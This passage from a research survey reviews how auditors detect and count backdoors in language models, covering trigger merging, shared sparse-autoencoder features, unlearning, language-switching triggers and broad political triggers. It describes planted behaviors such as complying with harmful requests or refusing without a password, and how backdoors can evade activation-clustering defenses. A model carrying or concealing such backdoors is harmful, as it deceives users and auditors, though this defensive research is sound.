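*Backdoor Collapse* gives the clearest example of merging. The researchers started with a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that classified the sentiment of film reviews. The attacker's trigger, "Current year: 2024", made the model begin its answer with "Aha". The researchers then planted two more triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", which both made the model answer "What can I say". They recorded the activation of the last prompt token and plotted it with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a flat map while trying to keep neighbors together.

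In layer 17, the prompts formed complicated patterns that differed by trigger. In the last layer, prompts with any of the three triggers lay close together and apart from ordinary prompts. An auditor who clustered the last layer would probably have found one hidden group instead of three.

One cluster may be the right answer for this model. The researchers attribute the merging to overwriting. After the extra training, the attacker's trigger also tended to make the model answer "What can I say", so all three triggers led to the same response. The training objective also included a term that pulled the activations of the two new triggers together, although the researchers report some overwriting without it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that backdoors with different responses would merge. The t-SNE maps also distort distances, so they don't show how far apart the groups were.

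The last layer is likely to group inputs by response because its activation at the final token determines the next word the model writes. Triggers that lead to the same first word therefore need similar activations there, and a hidden behavior that starts with an ordinary word doesn't need an unusual activation. This may be why the triggered harmful requests in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* moved toward the harmless ones, since the model is about to comply in both cases.

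The extra training also changed how the attacker's backdoor worked. Before it, disabling a single attention head (a part of the model that moves information between tokens) in the most important layer reduced the original trigger's success by 40% on average. Afterward, the reduction was 94%, and the most important layer was layer 4 instead of layer 18. Fine-tuning a suspect model before clustering its activations could therefore change the number of clusters.

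### Features that several backdoors share

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) looks for overlap between backdoors that produce different responses. It uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. The dictionary for the paper's main model, Qwen3-8B, has about 65,000 features.

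One study ran the same triggered prompts through a backdoored model and its clean original, then listed the ten features whose strength differed most. It did this for each of three backdoors. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it print a message about watching the user, and the third made it refuse to work without a password. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. If the lists were drawn at random from the feature dictionary, the chance of any overlap would be below 1%. But some features might change after almost any fine-tuning, so the overlap alone doesn't show that backdoors depend on the shared features.

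Mahmoud and colleagues therefore changed the activations directly. To suppress or amplify feature i, they replaced an activation h with

h + αd_i

where d_i is the feature's direction and α is negative for suppression and positive for amplification. The table shows how much suppressing each feature reduced a backdoor's success rate, in percent.

| Backdoor | Feature 3459 | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 | Feature 40485 | Feature 59906 |
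|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 98 | 89 | 98 | 16 | 56 |
| Prints a "watching" message | 100 | 97 | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0 | 100 | 44 | 68 | 30 |
| Gives harmful advice for one country | 14 | 81 | 79 | 8 | 65 |
| Misclassifies sentiment (fine-tuned) | 0 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Misclassifies sentiment (edited weights) | 22 | 5 | 42 | 7 | 3 |

The last four backdoors were not used to choose the features. Amplifying feature 3459 also worked, producing the fine-tuned sentiment behavior on 89% of prompts without a trigger and the harmful advice on 78%. Because the same feature can switch on different behaviors in different models, an auditor can use its activity to detect that some backdoor is active, but not to identify which one.

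The combination of features is more informative. Feature 33881 was the only one that mattered much for the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, while the refusal backdoor depended mainly on features 25828 and 40485. An auditor might separate these two backdoors by clustering all five features together. The two sentiment backdoors have the same kind of effect but reacted differently, so how a backdoor is planted may influence which cluster it falls into.

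Each backdoor was in its own copy of the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether several backdoors in one copy would merge. The shared features were only moderately good at detecting triggers. A classifier trained on ten features from the harmful-request backdoor had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.81 on other backdoors, depending on the model.

### Removing backdoors one at a time

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, did plant several behaviors in the same model. They gave each model eight backdoors, in four pairs:

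- continuing in French or in German
- describing something positive or something negative
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing in uppercase or in lowercase

Every trigger was a sequence of three uncommon words. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the model to ignore one trigger, using text in which it had no effect, and measured how well the other seven still worked.

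In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or the backdoors for letter case also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged. Further training on the same kind of text without triggers didn't weaken the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the suppression. In an 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, whose developers had planted the French and German triggers during pretraining, removing either backdoor also removed the other.

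An auditor could count mechanisms instead of responses by treating two backdoors as one whenever removing the first also removes the second. But the total would depend on which backdoor the auditor removed first, because the effect isn't always mutual. Removing "BOB" or "ALICE" weakened some other backdoors, while removing the others barely affected these two.

Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing how different removals change the model. On prompts with the French trigger, let m_l be the average change in the output of component l when they remove the French backdoor, and let m′_l be the change when they remove another one. Their distance is

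Σ_l |m_l − m′_l|

where the sum covers all the attention heads and feed-forward blocks. When this distance was small, the French backdoor usually stopped working too. Averaged over the backdoors, the rank correlation between the distance and the remaining success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the four Llama and Qwen models. The correlation includes measurements from throughout training, when both numbers tend to fall, so it probably overstates how well the distance predicts the final result. The distance also ignores the direction of each change, so two removals can score as similar even if they move activations in different directions.

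The triggers may have been too similar to support a general conclusion. Bouger and colleagues point out that the model could have learned to ignore any sequence of three strange words, which would disable several backdoors even if they had nothing else in common.

### A trigger that uses ordinary language processing

A backdoor's activations can also overlap with those of ordinary inputs. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the Gaperon triggers, three-word Latin phrases that make the model continue an English text in French or German. They asked whether a trigger uses its own attention heads or the ones that normally control the output language.

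They used activation patching. They ran the model on prompts with the real trigger and saved each head's average output. They then inserted that output into a run with a fake trigger and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They identified the heads that matter for ordinary French by repeating the procedure with French and English texts without triggers.

Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten most important heads in each case. Across three model sizes, between three and six of the ten were the same. In the 8-billion-parameter model, which has about 1,000 heads, the two lists shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random lists of ten would rarely share even one. The French and German triggers also shared at least five of their top ten heads. They conclude that methods that look for abnormal activations may miss these backdoors, because the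 backdoors work largely through normal parts of the model.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the same 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31:

1. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads combine the nine tokens of the trigger at the last token position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.
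2. The signal then stays at that position through the middle layers. In layers 17 to 26, a probe trained to tell French from English classifies the activations as English.
3. In the last layer, the feed-forward block turns the signal into a preference for French words. This block accounts for about 62% of the effect.

The trigger stopped working when the researchers corrupted the last position at any layer, so the signal must be there even where the probe doesn't detect it. They suggest it travels in a subspace at right angles to the direction that normally distinguishes French from English. Their evidence for this exact geometry is weaker, because that direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29.

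The two studies are compatible because a trigger can have its own representation in the middle of the network and still use ordinary components near the output. For French, the heads with the strongest overlap in Lasnier and colleagues' comparison are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probe misses the signal.

### How the layer and token change the count

Clustering could give a different answer at each depth for this trigger. In the first few layers, the last token's activation contains little information about the trigger, so triggered prompts would mix with other English prompts. In the middle layers they could form their own cluster, because clustering doesn't depend on the direction that a language probe uses. In the last layer they might join ordinary French text. Kulumba and colleagues didn't cluster the activations, so this is a prediction from their results.

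In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested how much the layer matters for individual features. They trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and looked for features that are active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They also tried amplifying a feature on prompts without the trigger (steering) and removing features on triggered prompts (ablation). The table gives the best results for French, which may come from different autoencoders.

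| Layer | Triggered examples in the autoencoder's training data | F1 for detecting the trigger | French output after steering | Reduction in French output after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.02% | 0.95 | 95% | 38 points |
| 15 | 1% | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| 26 | 0.02% | 0.30 | 5% | 6 points |
| 26 | 1% | 0.87 | 28% | 6 points |

An auditor who looked only at layer 26 could easily have missed the trigger, especially without extra triggered examples in the training data, which only someone who already knows the trigger can add. The French and German triggers shared some features in the 8-billion-parameter model but not in the 1-billion-parameter one, so the number of separate mechanisms may depend on model size.

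The choice of token position also matters. In these experiments the trigger came at the end of the prompt, so its last token was also the prompt's last token. If a trigger appears earlier, the final token contains information about it only after attention heads have moved it there. Averaging over all tokens avoids having to choose a position, but it dilutes the trigger's effect. If a trigger changes the activations of nine tokens in a 200-token prompt, averaging shrinks the change to 4.5% of its size, while differences in topic between prompts largely remain.

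An auditor could cluster activations from several layers and positions and compare the results, but there is no rule for combining the cluster counts. Suppose three triggers form three clusters in layer 17 but only one in the last layer. Both counts can be accurate, because the clusters in layer 17 reflect how the model detects the triggers, while the cluster in the last layer reflects the output it is about to produce.

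### Triggers without a fixed wording

One planted behavior can also respond to more inputs than the attacker intended. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 backdoored models for testing defenses. Some of them comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains one of a set of trigger phrases, such as "President Biden" or "POTUS Joe". In Llama 3.1 8B, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, up to 97% of the time, although none of these phrases were in the poisoned data. The model had apparently learned a broader trigger, something like "prominent American politician".

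Part of this effect may be unrelated to politicians. Random tokens had a median success rate of 53% against the same model's refusals, so the model was easy to manipulate in general, though 97% is still far higher.

A broad trigger like this makes it unclear what clustering should count. Prompts about Biden, Trump and Obama could form three clusters, and an auditor might report three behaviors when the attacker planted one. The prompts could also fall into a large cluster about politics, in which most prompts contain no harmful request for the backdoor to act on. Hughes and colleagues also include a backdoor triggered by a topic, with no trigger phrase. It makes the model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he is relevant.

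A backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase can also respond to variants of that phrase. Kulumba and colleagues found that four of the five other word orders of the Latin trigger worked at least 96% of the time, while complete reversal worked 70% of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that words other than the planted trigger can also set off a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference. If a layer still represents the exact wording, each variant could form its own cluster, in addition to any splitting caused by the shape of the groups.

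### When a cluster is an ordinary feature

A cluster may be real and distinct but unrelated to any attack. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger cannot be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature.

In their first example of a backdoor, they pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet. A classifier trained on these images became more likely to classify a photograph of something else as a cat when someone added a hat to it. The altered training images still had the correct labels, and some real photographs also show cats with hats. Even if clustering separated the cats with hats perfectly, the auditor couldn't tell from the cluster whether an attacker had added the hats.

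Their second example occurs in the original ImageNet data, without an attacker. Tennis balls are such a strong sign of the label "tennis ball" that adding a small one to another photograph can change the classifier's answer. Deer antlers have a similar effect on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Someone could exploit either feature after training, just like a planted trigger. Tao and colleagues' natural backdoors, such as the word "tomatoes" in film reviews, are further examples.

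The argument is strongest for the training-set auditor, who wants to find data that someone has tampered with. An auditor who only wants to know what a model does under unusual conditions might also count the tennis ball as a hidden behavior. But a classifier can have hundreds of such shortcuts, and the auditor would have to decide which are important enough to count, so the number of hidden behaviors would depend on that decision as well as on the model.

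Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can work against every possible attacker, except when the data can take only a very small number of values. A detector therefore needs some assumption about the attacker, whether or not its designers state it. They add that detection can still succeed in specific situations, which fits the good results in many experiments.

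The clustering methods in this area assume latent separability. Khaddaj and colleagues note that poisoning designed to remove this separability has defeated these defenses. The assumption can also fail in simpler cases. In their tests of four standard attacks on CIFAR-10, in which the attacker adds a mark to images and changes their labels, activation clustering left every attack's success rate within one percentage point of its undefended level.

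### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Some assumption is unavoidable, and Khaddaj and colleagues base theirs on the attacker's aim. A useful trigger must have a large effect on the model, so they assume the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They argue that if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defense would have no basis for flagging the planted one instead.

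They define strength by asking how much one more example changes the result. Let g(k) be the model's average score for the correct label on examples with a feature, when the training set contains k other examples with that feature. The feature's strength at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The assumption is that this strength is greater for a trigger present in p training examples than for any other feature present in p examples. The strengths are compared at a fixed fraction of p, usually one half.

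Estimating the strength takes a lot of computing because the defense trains 100,000 small networks for each attack, each on a random half of the data. It then fits a table of weights that estimate how much including one example in training raises the score on another. The strength of a set of examples is approximately the average weight of its members on one another, minus the average weight of all other examples on them. The defense searches for sets with high strength and removes the examples that appear in them most often.

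Removing the top-ranked 10% of the data (20% in one case) and retraining cut the success rate of all eight attacks tested to at most 3.6%. The assumption failed for one attack, which poisoned 5% of the data. Half of the poisoned images were enough to plant the backdoor, so adding one more had almost no effect and the measured strength was near zero. Training on random 30% subsets instead solved the problem.

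The assumption that a trigger is the strongest feature cannot hold for several unrelated triggers at once. Suppose two triggers each appear in 500 examples, and the first trigger's examples influence one another twice as strongly as the second's do. The strongest set of 500 is then the first trigger's, so the second trigger violates the assumption, even though its backdoor may still work well. The argument that a defense has no reason to prefer the weaker feature doesn't apply here, because the auditor wants to find both triggers.

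An auditor could remove the first set and search again, and the second trigger might then rank first. But a clean training set also has a strongest feature, such as the tennis ball, so the search always returns another candidate and the auditor can't tell from it when to stop.

In practice the method may still catch several triggers. It searches for sets of ten sizes, from 10 to 5,120 examples, with 1,000 random starting points for each, and then combines the results into one ranking. The defense also worked on attacks that used three marks, one on each poisoned image. But all three marks led to the same label, and the researchers inserted them together when they tested the backdoor, so these attacks were very different from three separate behaviors. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) points out that researchers developed existing defenses for single-trigger attacks, so it is uncertain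 how well they work against several triggers.

### Connecting a cluster to a behavior

The easiest way for an auditor to test whether a suspicious cluster corresponds to a behavior is to compare outputs. If the inputs in the cluster share a phrase or a circumstance, the auditor can add it to unrelated inputs, remove it from the original ones, and check whether the model's answers change consistently. Clusters that lead to the same change may correspond to a single behavior. The auditor still has to choose how broadly to describe the change, since switching to French and switching to German could count as one behavior or two.

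The comparison needs a baseline, because some models change their answers very easily. Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger and about 24,000 random tokens to test prompts, then ranked these additions by how often they produced the harmful behavior. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. In a backdoored safety classifier based on Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens also changed the answer from "unsafe" to "safe". An auditor testing only one suspicious phrase on that model would almost certainly have mistaken it for the trigger.

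A second test is to intervene on the activations. The auditor can compute a direction by subtracting the average activation of ordinary inputs from the cluster's average. Adding it to ordinary activations shows whether the behavior appears, and suppressing it in the cluster's activations shows whether the behavior stops. Mahmoud and colleagues tried this with prompts known to contain the trigger instead of a cluster. For the harmful-request backdoor, suppressing the direction reduced the success rate by 80%, and adding it produced the behavior on 90% of prompts without the trigger.

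This test can distinguish a cause of the behavior from a sign of the trigger. In Antoun and colleagues' experiments, one layer-15 feature detected the German trigger with an F1 of 0.95 when the autoencoder's training data had few triggered examples, but steering under the same conditions produced German at most 7% of the time. Even a successful intervention doesn't show that a behavior has its own mechanism. Mahmoud and colleagues derived a direction from one backdoor, and suppressing it also reduced the success of the refusal backdoor by 77%. The auditor should therefore test each cluster's direction on the behaviors linked to the other clusters, and also check that the model still works normally. For example, corrupting the last token position stopped the French trigger completely but also damaged the model's other abilities.

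An auditor who has the training set can also retrain the model without the cluster's examples and check whether the behavior disappears. Exclusionary reclassification also retrains without the cluster, but uses the new network to relabel the removed examples. In one of Khaddaj and colleagues' attacks, removing the examples that their method ranked highest reduced the attack's success rate from 88% to 0.8%. To check whether any loss of data would have the same effect, the auditor can retrain again without a random sample of the same size.

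Retraining a large language model from scratch is usually too expensive. Auditors who have identified the trigger can instead use Bouger and colleagues' cheaper procedure, which took only 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens. However, it is less specific than retraining, because training the model to ignore one trigger can disable others.

A negative result from retraining is also hard to interpret. If a behavior survives retraining without a cluster, the cluster may be unrelated to it, or the few poisoned examples left in the training data may be enough to keep the backdoor working, as Le and colleagues' results on code models suggest.
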